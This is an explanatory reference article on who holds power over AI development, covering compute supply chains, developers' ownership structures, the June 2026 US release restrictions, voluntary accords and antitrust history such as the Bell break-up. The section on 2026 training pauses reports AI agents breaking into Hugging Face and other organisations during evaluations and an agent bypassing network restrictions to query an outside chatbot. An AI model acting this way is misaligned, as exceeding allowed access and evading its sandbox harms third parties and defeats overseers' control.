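# Changing who holds power over AI development: policies, institutions and the historical evidence

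## What is power over AI development, and who has it?

Power over AI development is the ability to decide which AI models to train, release or stop, or to set the conditions under which others make those decisions. A handful of companies hold much of it. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and xAI (Grok) are the best-known frontier developers, which are companies or laboratories that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. Chinese firms such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are close competitors. Politicians, economists and safety researchers have proposed many ways to change who holds this power, including breaking up companies, buying public stakes in them, building public laboratories and signing treaties.

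In the narrow sense, power over AI development consists of decision rights, meaning the recognised authority to decide or veto what a developer trains, releases or stops. The political economist Susan Strange offered a wider sense of power by distinguishing direct influence over a decision from structural power, the capacity to shape the framework in which others decide. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) applies her idea to AI and locates structural power in control over finance, infrastructure, supply chains, standards and cloud platforms, and in ownership of models and data. The article is a conceptual synthesis and tests no hypothesis, so it cannot settle which of these matters most. It does give a reason to look beyond the laboratories, since a company with the legal right to train a model may still need somebody else's data centre to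 do it.

### The AI supply chain

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training program repeatedly adjusts as it processes text, images and other data. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. "Compute" usually means the chips, data centres and electricity involved. The layers of the AI supply chain run from chip design and manufacture through cloud services and models to applications.

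The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train their models. AMD competes with it, and Google designs its own chips with help from Broadcom. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. The balance between countries is quite different for raw materials. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts China's share of the world's rare-earth refining at roughly 90%.

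The finished chips go into data centres. Developers own some of these data centres, but cloud companies own much of the capacity and rent it out. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together sell well over half of the world's rented cloud infrastructure. The developers come next, followed by the makers of applications such as coding assistants or customer-service tools. These applications send requests to a model over the internet through an application programming interface (API).

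How a developer releases a model determines who can later take it away. If the developer publishes the weights, others can run and modify the model on their own machines. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers they control, and can cut off any user at any time. Google works at almost every level of AI development. It designs chips, rents out computing, trains Gemini, sells applications and owns a large stake in Anthropic, one of its main competitors.

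### Four sources of power

People can gain power over AI development by controlling its inputs, owning AI companies, exercising public authority or refusing to take part. Any one of these can be enough to change a decision.

The main inputs to AI development are compute, capital, data and skilled staff, and capital can buy much of the other three. The largest cloud and internet companies will spend roughly $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, who cite projections of more than $1 trillion in total capital spending for 2027. Anthropic is one of the few organisations that can raise money on anything like this scale. It sold $81.3 billion of shares when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026). But it had also signed leases and purchase contracts worth about $895.4 billion,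 almost all of them for computing power and related infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is about 27 times its revenue for the first nine months of the year.

Many of Anthropic's suppliers are also its financiers. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought a further $26 billion of its shares in a private placement alongside the public sale. The Tech Portal valued Amazon's and Google's stakes at more than $100 billion each, and each stake is over 6% of the company even on the fully diluted share count. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an account on an investment platform, puts Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion, some of it conditional on milestones. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a financing vehicle that bought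 Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle carries about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion. Much of the money returns to the suppliers, because chip companies are funding a customer that will buy their chips. These figures cover only Anthropic, whose listing obliges it to disclose far more than a private company would, but OpenAI has similar ties with Microsoft, its long-standing investor and cloud supplier.

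Skilled staff are also scarce, and they are mobile. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that foreign-born people make up as much as 70% of technical staff at the leading American laboratories. Data are probably the least concentrated input, since anyone with enough storage can collect text from the public web. But copyright gives some owners a claim. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a vendor's page for investors, records a first payment of $450 million in August 2026 under Anthropic's settlement with book authors.

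Company law recognises ownership more plainly than any other source of power. A share combines voting rights, which give the holder a say in company decisions, with cash-flow rights, which give a claim on the profits, but the two can be separated. All five of the big American developers are structured so that outside investors cannot outvote whoever is in control, however much they invest.

| Developer | Who controls it |
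|---|---|
| OpenAI | A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the board of the for-profit company |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the general vote; a trust elects four of the seven directors |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet owns it, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of Alphabet's votes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes |
| xAI | SpaceX owns it, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX |

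Amazon's $100 billion stake in Anthropic gives it a large claim on future profits but rather little authority over what the company trains. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each ordinary share carries one vote, but all the ordinary shares together carry 49.9% of the vote on general matters. A single special share, which the founders hold through a separate company, carries the rest. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the founders also have a majority in electing the directors whom the trust does not choose. Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) is that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

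Governments can hold power over AI development without owning shares in AI companies, although some politicians have proposed public stakes. A legislature can require a review before a model is released. In China, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration before it offers a generative model to the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 large models that had completed the filing by the end of 2025. The European Union can enforce its rules on the most capable general-purpose models from August 2026.

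Governments are also customers and can use procurement as a threat. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales across the federal government. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* recounts that the company had insisted on safeguards against the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to AllMind, a federal court in California ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation. If that is right, the judicial branch protected a developer that had refused the executive branch, but only after the developer had borne the consequences for some months.

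Staff can also refuse by resigning, customers by taking their business elsewhere, and suppliers by ending contracts. Cape Fear Advisors cite a contract in SpaceX's prospectus under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two clusters of data centres. The agreement runs to May 2029, but either side can cancel on ninety days' notice. SpaceX owns xAI, so Musk could withdraw computing from a competitor of his own laboratory. It is unclear whether he would give up $15 billion a year in rent to do so, but Anthropic has to plan for the possibility, and no vote by its shareholders can remove it.

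### The release restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government decided who could use the newest models of two companies in which it had no controlling stake. Anthropic had just launched Fable 5, for the general public, and Mythos 5, a more restricted counterpart with strong cybersecurity abilities. On 12 June the Commerce Department wrote to the company, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

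The Commerce Department acted under export law by sending an "is-informed letter", which notifies a single company that certain transactions need a licence. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the two provisions that the department invoked. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place temporary controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

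Both were legally doubtful. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over such access. The lawyers also found no precedent for turning a rule about particular countries into a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world. One customer, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

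Outsiders could not easily judge whether the order was justified. Another company had told officials that its researchers could get round the safeguards, a practice known as jailbreaking. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. Three days later, Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) noted that the letter was not public and that nearly everything known about it was second-hand, much of it from interested parties. Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but it objected to how this was done and asked for a statutory process with clear, transparent rules.

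The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported that the department dropped the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Fable 5 began to return on 1 July. According to DW, one of the commitments was to detect and address security risks proactively.

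The White House's cyber policy office and its science and technology policy office asked OpenAI, without a legal order, to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first such request to an American company before a release. An executive order of 2 June had told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for early government access, but the scheme did not yet exist.

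OpenAI agreed and opened a preview on 26 June. About 20 companies had access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", The Decoder reported. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then ran additional tests, OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, and the administration gave its permission. The public launch was on 9 July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*.

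OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but the request probably carried more weight because a competitor had just lost its two best models in one evening. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School, who described these events as "a backdoor licensing regime". They also report critics' worry that a system without published criteria or appeals would let officials favour some companies over others.

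Founders and shareholders kept all their votes during those weeks, but they did not decide when to release the models. The government's hold covered only access and release, and neither company had to stop training anything. In each case the hold lasted less than three weeks and ended in negotiations for which the government needed the companies' technical help.

### More developers, or more people with a say

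The day after the order against Anthropic, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights and advertised it as a model that no border could close off. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted a product as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser read all three as responses to Washington. A frontier model can't be trained that quickly, so only the timing and marketing can have been a response. Chinese open-weight models did attract customers, going from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models, in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. But OpenRouter's users shop around, and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic may behave quite differently.

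All this increases the number of developers and gives users more alternatives, but it gives nobody a vote or a veto on what Anthropic trains next. A different kind of change gives more people a say in existing developers' decisions, for instance as directors, shareholders with effective votes, or officials who can block a release. The US government gained such a say in June without adding a developer. Anthropic's listing made neither kind of change. It brought in many new owners, but none of them can outvote the founders.

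These two changes are easy to confuse because both are called spreading power. New developers may also be less independent than they appear. Rio's model depends on Alibaba's work, and Anthropic rents computing power from the owner of xAI. The two changes can also conflict, because a veto has less effect when more developers are outside its reach. For example, while Fable 5 was offline on the US government's orders, anyone in the world with suitable hardware could download GLM-5.2.

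## How does a transfer of power differ from friction?

A transfer of power is a lasting change in who holds decision rights over AI development or the resources it needs. Friction adds cost or delay but is designed to leave those rights and resources with the same holders. Suppose a legislature requires every developer to test its models for three months before release. If the developer reads the results and decides for itself whether to go ahead, the law has added friction. If a regulator reads them and can refuse the release, the developer has lost part of that decision, even though the cost and delay might be the same.

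A company's complaints are a poor guide to whether it faces a transfer of power or only friction. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest developers for a narrow class of models. Much of the industry still fought it, according to a report by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

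### A four-part test

Four questions help to tell a transfer of power from friction:

1. Who decides afterwards, either about the models or about the resources needed to build them?
2. Do the new decision-makers have money, computing power and expertise that do not come from the incumbents, meaning the companies that held the power before?
3. Does the change outlast the pressure that produced it?
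4. Can the losers undo it?

The test is this reference's own synthesis of work by four writers, none of whom had today's AI companies in mind, and it doesn't produce a score. If the same people still make the decisions and hold the same resources after the policy takes effect, the policy is friction. A transfer is partial if somebody new makes the decisions but depends on the company for expertise or could lose the authority within months.

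The restrictions of June 2026 were partial in this sense. The Commerce Department controlled access to Anthropic's two newest models, but only for almost three weeks and with the companies' technical help. As Koonin (2026) points out in *Regulating AI Development*, the executive order of 2 June expressly stated that it should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. But the department could presumably send another letter under export law, so the episode may have left it with some lasting power.

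### The ideas behind the test

Susan Strange's concept of structural power explains why resources matter as well as formal authority. In *States and Markets* (1988), she traced this power to control over security, production, finance and knowledge. Herrera applies her idea to countries far from the AI frontier, which may adopt AI widely without controlling any of the finance or infrastructure it depends on. A health ministry in such a country could have full legal authority over AI in its hospitals and still have to accept whatever its foreign supplier offers.

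The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *American Capitalism* (1952) that strong customers and suppliers can restrain a powerful company, just as competitors can. He called this countervailing power. His examples included retail chains that forced down manufacturers' prices and unions that bargained with large industrial employers. Each could withhold something the company needed. Galbraith thought that government could help people who were too weak to organise by themselves, as American labour law had helped unions in the 1930s.

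Galbraith himself noted that countervailing power works badly when demand outruns supply, because a seller with a queue of buyers has little reason to give way to any of them. Buyers of scarce AI chips often face such a seller. The economist George Stigler objected in *The Economist Plays with Blocs* (1954) that Galbraith had not explained why bargaining between two powerful sides would eliminate monopoly gains instead of redistributing them. A cloud company that drives a hard bargain with a laboratory, for example, may keep the savings for itself.

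A regulator without its own expertise has a similar weakness. The AI Now Institute writes that the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that evaluate models, drew up many of their validation standards with companies such as Scale AI and Anthropic. This cooperation may produce better tests, but it also makes it harder for the institutes to contradict the companies.

The questions about lasting and undoing come mainly from André Gorz, an Austrian-French socialist with close ties to trade unions. *André Gorz and the Path Between Reform and Revolution* (Engler and Engler, 2021) traces his idea of the "non-reformist reform", a limited gain that leaves its winners better placed to win the next one. His main example was greater worker control over production. Gorz also cared about how people won a reform. A pay rise that workers win by striking differs from an equal rise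 the employer grants as a favour, because the strikers have learned what they can do.

Gorz warned that opponents could erode any gain unless the winners quickly followed it with new demands. Engler and Engler concede that his standards were ambiguous. In his own example, a programme to build 500,000 homes could subsidise landowners or expropriate them, and he would not classify the reform until he knew which. Later activists have turned his idea into checklists. The questions reproduced in Democracy Uprising's *Making Our Demands Both Practical and Visionary* include whether an initiative spreads power and control or concentrates them.

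The four-part test is based on Gorz's concern with durability, but not on his aim of replacing capitalism. It is also not based on the assumption that spreading power is good, so a lasting transfer to a single intelligence agency would pass as easily as one to a trade union.

Donella Meadows, an American systems analyst, gave a reason to distinguish adjusting a system from changing who runs it. In Whole Earth's *Places to Intervene in a System* (1997), she ranked nine places to intervene, with numbers such as taxes, subsidies and standards at the bottom and the rules of the system much higher. She guessed that 95% of attention goes to the numbers. Meadows (1999), in *Places to Intervene in a System*, extended the list to twelve and kept that order. The summary in *Leverage Points* includes her advice to look at who has power over the rules. Raising a fine for unsafe releases from $1 million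 to $10 million changes a number, while letting somebody else decide what counts as unsafe changes who has power over a rule.

But Meadows also gave a reason to doubt that transfers of power achieve much. She put replacing the people in charge in the same category as adjusting numbers. She thought new people would not change a system much if they acted on the same information, rules and goals. For example, a government could take over a frontier laboratory to beat a foreign rival, then train much the same models on much the same schedule. This would rightly count as a transfer of power under the test, but that result would not show whether the laboratory had become safer. Meadows based her ranking on long experience of modelling rather than on measurement, and presented her list as an invitation to think.

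### Policies that leave power differences untouched

Kak and Myers West (2023) argued in *AI Now 2023 Landscape* that reformers should abandon some popular AI policies because those policies do little about differences in power. They mainly criticized the reliance on audits, in which somebody inspects an AI system for bias or other faults. In its chapter on audits, the AI Now Institute objects that companies can absorb requirements to document and evaluate their systems as a cost of doing business. The standards are also vague. For example, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to undergo audits for systemic risks to fundamental rights, which leaves auditors a great deal of discretion. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithmic auditing firms, said she would never audit Facebook, because its harms were too diffuse for any template.

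The AI Now Institute's stronger claim is that audits displace measures that would change more. Its example is Washington state's facial recognition law, which passed with Microsoft's support. According to the institute, the law required audits and consultation, while many campaigners wanted to ban police use of the technology. The example shows that a company preferred the milder law, but not that a ban would have passed if nobody had proposed audits. The institute offers no case where that can be checked.

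Some evidence also suggests that disclosure can work without any power to forbid. Meadows describes a 1986 US law that required factories to report their hazardous air emissions publicly. It set no limits or fines, yet emissions had fallen 40% by 1990. She does not say how much they would have fallen without the law. Still, it gave neighbours and journalists information that only the factories had held, and they could use it against the owners. The AI Now Institute similarly sees value in audits by journalists and independent researchers who have no contract with the company, and credits these audits with galvanising opposition to harmful systems. It objects most strongly to audits where the company chooses and pays the auditor.

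The AI Now Institute recommended requiring companies to demonstrate that a product is fit for release, instead of relying on audits. It also counted bans and moratoria among the structural curbs it wanted. A moratorium on AI training fits awkwardly in that category, because a company can declare one for itself.

### The training pauses and the White House accord

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own work in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) for two weeks. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during Anthropic's evaluations. The company halted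 external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused the riskier simulated environments in which its models practise, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI went further in September. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that an agent in a training run had bypassed network restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), tied the decision to earlier incidents instead. It also reported that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

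The pauses were friction rather than a transfer of power, because in every case the company decided to stop and kept the right to decide when to resume. No chips, money or votes changed hands. Outsiders put pressure on OpenAI, including through a Senate investigation into the Hugging Face breach, but none gained a veto over the next training run. Promises to pause are also easy to withdraw. Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The pauses may well have made an accident less likely, which would be a good reason for them.

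The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 involved the government but transferred little power. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. He said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

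An external auditor could be the start of a real transfer of power if it could stop a training run and the company could not dismiss it. The same is true of the embedded evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit that month. But under a voluntary accord, the auditor has authority only as long as the company consents to it.

A pause that Congress imposed would be quite different from the halts that industry leaders ordered themselves, which left power in their hands. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the bill would ban superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety regulations exist and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, wrote on social media that an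 immediate halt to frontier training would take power out of industry leaders' hands. His claim holds for a halt that a government orders and can prolong.

| Measure | Who decides | Independent resources | Outlasts the pressure? | Can the companies undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pauses, 2026 | The companies | None moved | Only as long as the company chooses | Yes |
| White House accord | The companies | An auditor who needs their consent | Unclear | Yes |
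| June 2026 restrictions | The Commerce Department | Legal powers, but little technical independence | The hold did not, the precedent may | Partly, through talks or the courts |
| Sanders–Casar bill, if enacted | Congress and a new agency | Depends on the agency's budget and staff | Yes, until repeal | Only through Congress or the courts |

### Friction can move power anyway

Costs that apply to everyone can still change who is in the market. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs every developer $50 million a year, whatever its size. That is 25% of revenue for a firm with $200 million in revenue, but 0.125% for a firm with $40 billion. If both had been making a profit of 20% on revenue, the small firm's $40 million profit would become a $10 million loss, while the large firm would keep more than 99% of its $8 billion profit. The small firm might then give up frontier training or sell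 itself to a competitor. If it did, fewer people would be deciding what to train, even though nobody had intended a transfer of power.

This holds only if the cost is fixed. A levy of 1% of revenue would take $2 million from the small firm and $400 million from the large one, so it would not favour either in this way.

Privacy law offers some evidence. The EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) recorded which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after that date. The vendors supply services such as advertising and audience measurement. One week after enforcement began, the websites' use of vendors for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so the relative concentration of the vendor market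 rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from vendors that handle personal data, and the relative shares of vendors owned by Google and Facebook grew.

Overall vendor use and concentration had returned to roughly their earlier levels by the end of 2018, although the change persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely. The mechanism also differs from the $50 million example, because websites chose which vendors to keep and may have felt safer with well-known ones, regardless of what compliance cost the vendors. The study therefore supports the claim that a uniform rule can favour the largest firms, at least for some months. It is much weaker evidence about whether a safety law would do so among a few frontier developers, since all of them are already large.

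Legislators can address this problem by exempting small firms, and several American states have done so. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold, and Illinois's SB 315 also has a size threshold. In California, the firm with $200 million in the example would avoid the heaviest duties, and therefore most of the cost if those duties accounted for most of it.

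Thresholds also have problems. If a firm had to bear the full $50 million as soon as its revenue passed $500 million, it would lose 10% of its revenue, still 80 times the large firm's burden. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of a developer's importance. A laboratory could raise billions from investors, train a frontier model and stay below the threshold because it had nothing to sell yet. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have covered such a laboratory because it applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute. The exemptions would also disappear if Congress pre-empted the state laws that contain them.

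Friction also transfers power when it slows only some developers. A laboratory that pauses alone gives its competitors time to catch up, and a country that slows its own laboratories does the same for foreign ones. This is one reason companies that say they would welcome a slower pace ask for everyone to slow down together.

### Delay as a way to buy time

The best argument for friction is that delay may give people time to build institutions that could later take power. Such institutions take years to set up. New York's RAISE Act, which mostly requires companies to provide documents and reports, passed the legislature in June 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, more than eighteen months later. An agency able to evaluate frontier models itself would also need to hire scarce engineers and pay for its own computing power.

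Meadows makes the argument more generally. Some processes reinforce themselves, as when money in the bank earns interest that earns more interest. AI development has such a loop, since better models bring in revenue that pays for the chips to train still better ones. She thought that slowing such a loop was usually more effective than strengthening the forces that hold it back, because it gives those forces time to work. She compared this to driving too fast, where it is better to slow down than to ask for more responsive brakes. Responding too late is especially dangerous when damage becomes irreversible past some threshold. On this view, friction is more useful than its place near the bottom of her list suggests.

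Koonin, a fellow of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, calls sustained restraint on AI development "probably unsustainable" for any country. Limits on nuclear weapons required most countries to give up something they could do without. Limits on AI development would mean forgoing better diagnosis, faster drug discovery and higher productivity, and the doctors, farmers and software developers who benefit would object. He also expects governments to defect from any agreement once compliance becomes burdensome.

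Koonin overstates some of this. He writes that a determined developer needs only a credit card and a cloud account, which is true of modest models but not of frontier models that need many thousands of chips. His political argument is harder to dismiss. If he is right, any delay will be short, and it will be worth having only if somebody is ready to use it. Incumbents can also use the delay to lobby and buy more chips, and they can wait longer than a small competitor could.

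The Sanders–Casar bill deals with this by making new federal safety regulations the condition for lifting the pause. Developers would have equally strong reasons to want the regulations finished quickly and to want them weak, while opponents of AI would have a reason to stall. OpenAI's two-week pause in August avoided that conflict because the company could start again without anyone else's agreement, but two weeks is too short to recruit any inspectors.

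## What happened when governments broke up or opened earlier monopolies?

Competition authorities can order two kinds of remedy against a dominant company. A structural remedy changes ownership or assets, for example by splitting the company or making it sell a business. A conduct remedy regulates the company's behavior without changing ownership, for example by making it license its patents to anyone who asks. Structural remedies are more likely to transfer power because someone new gets the factories, networks or customers, although a break-up can change less than it appears to. Conduct remedies can also give other companies something valuable.

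Break-ups of monopolies are rare. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) reports that the 1984 division of the Bell telephone system was the only one in a century under section 2 of the Sherman Act, the American law against monopolising a market by anticompetitive means. (Congress used a separate statute to force large electricity holding companies to simplify or dissolve after 1935.) *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, ProMarket, 2023) argues that a break-up can be enormously costly, and that competition law therefore often relies on rules of conduct, such as the EU's Digital Markets Act. Most of the evidence comes from a handful of American cases, which changed very different things.

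| Intervention | What others gained | What the incumbent or its owners kept |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil, 1911 | Separate boards for 34 companies | The same shareholders owned every piece |
| German chemical patents, from 1917 | American firms could use the patents | The German companies' business at home |
| Aluminium plants, from 1945 | Reynolds and Kaiser got government-built plants | Alcoa's own plants |
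| Bell decree, 1956 | Free use of 7,820 patents | The telephone network, factories and laboratories |
| Bell break-up, 1984 | Seven new companies ran the local networks | Long-distance service, manufacturing and most of Bell Laboratories |
| Microsoft settlement, 2002 | Technical information, and more freedom for PC makers | Windows, Office and all its owners |

### The Bell decree of 1956

In the 1950s the operating companies of American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T) controlled 85% of local telephone facilities in the US and 98% of long-distance ones. They bought all their equipment from AT&T's manufacturing arm, Western Electric, which relied on inventions from the group's research arm, Bell Laboratories. The whole group was called the Bell System.

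The US government sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T and divide it into three competing manufacturers, but achieved neither. The Defense Department, which depended on AT&T for military research and to run a nuclear weapons laboratory, lobbied to keep AT&T and Western Electric together. Attorney General Herbert Brownell asked AT&T to suggest concessions "with no real injury", and the settlement of January 1956 broadly followed a list that AT&T had submitted in June 1954. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) shows that AT&T's shares gained about 11% relative to those of other large companies in early 1954, while the two sides were discussing how to settle, which suggests that investors did not expect the outcome to hurt the company.

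The settlement was a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. It gave nearly any applicant free use of Bell's 7,820 existing patents, which were 1.3% of all US patents then in force, and allowed only reasonable royalties on later ones. It also barred Bell from any business other than telecommunications.

To find out whether the free licences led to more invention, Watzinger and colleagues counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. Inventors must cite the patents they build on, even when those patents are free to use. The researchers matched 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 others from the same year and technology class that had received the same number of citations up to 1949. In simplified form, they estimated:

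citations = a + b₁ × Bell + b₂ × Period + b₃ × (Bell × Period)

Here "Bell" equals 1 for a Bell patent and 0 for any other, and "Period" equals 1 for the years from 1955 to 1960, when companies either expected the free licences or already had them. The coefficient b₃ is the extra change in citations to Bell patents compared with the matched ones, and it was 0.020 citations per patent per year. Without the decree, a Bell patent would have received an estimated 0.115 citations per year, so the increase was 0.020/0.115, or about 17%.

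Citations of Bell patents and of the matched patents had followed almost the same trend until 1954. Four large companies, including General Electric and RCA, gained nothing from the decree because they already had patent-sharing arrangements with Bell, and their citations of Bell patents did not rise. This makes it unlikely that Bell's technologies had simply become more promising around 1955.

Most of the increase came from newcomers. Young companies and inventors with few patents cited Bell's patents 32% more, while the increase for everyone else was about 6% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Before the decree, Bell charged royalties of 1% to 6% of the sales price and offered lower rates to companies that licensed their own patents in return, but start-ups had little to offer.

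The government had brought the case to open the market for telephone equipment, yet almost none of the extra citations came from patents in that field. Bell's operating companies were still by far the largest customers for this equipment. They continued to favour Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. Other manufacturers therefore had little use for a licence to build better telephones, because they could not sell the telephones. Judge Stanley Barnes, who was involved in the case, had dismissed licensing at reasonable rates as "only good window dressing" in 1954.

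Bell had no such hold over customers in other industries. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the lawsuit with allowing an independent American semiconductor industry to start, because it led Bell to license the transistor liberally. The journal version of the study (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) also reports a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. The decree therefore transferred hardly any power in telephony but some in electronics, where new firms could use Bell's inventions and Bell could no longer compete with them.

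### The Bell break-up of 1984

Competitors kept complaining that Bell shut them out. In 1974 the Justice Department sued again on much the same grounds, and the Defense Department again objected. William Baxter, who ran the case under President Reagan, refused to drop it despite pressure from within the administration. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local operating companies.

Seven regional companies, nicknamed the Baby Bells, ran the local networks from 1 January 1984. They had to connect every long-distance provider on equal terms and could not manufacture equipment. Because the break-up came with these rules, it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

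The Baby Bells soon used their freedom to choose suppliers. Western Electric's share of the equipment that Bell companies bought fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. The number of American companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. These figures are better evidence than any patent count that control over a decision changed hands, because the people who bought telephone equipment no longer worked for a company that made it.

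Watzinger and Schnitzer studied how Bell's break-up affected invention. Using the patent office's narrow technology groups, they compared the 232 in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974 with 6,144 related groups in which it had received fewer. The two sets followed similar trends until 1982, when AT&T announced the break-up. From then until 1990, American inventors filed 19.0% more patents per year in Bell's fields than the comparison would predict (95% confidence interval 7.0% to 31.1%), or about 1,065 extra patents a year.

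This 19% is not directly comparable with the 17% for the 1956 decree, because the earlier figure measures citations of existing patents and the later one measures new patents in a field. The more informative difference is that the break-up was followed by more invention in telecommunications itself, which decades of regulation and free licences had failed to bring about. Companies that already held patents accounted for 63% of the increase, so many of the beneficiaries had the expertise but had lacked access to customers.

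Many people had feared that the break-up would ruin Bell Laboratories. To estimate its effect, Watzinger and Schnitzer compared Bell with a "synthetic" Bell, a weighted average of companies whose earlier patenting resembled Bell's (49% IBM, 40% Kodak and 11% General Electric). AT&T and the other successor companies filed about 107 (24%) fewer patents a year than this comparison predicted, but about 16 more a year that were among the most cited 10% in their field. The study may overstate the overall fall, because the government dropped its attempt to break up IBM on the day it announced the AT&T settlement. If that freed IBM to invent more, the comparison predicted too many patents for Bell.

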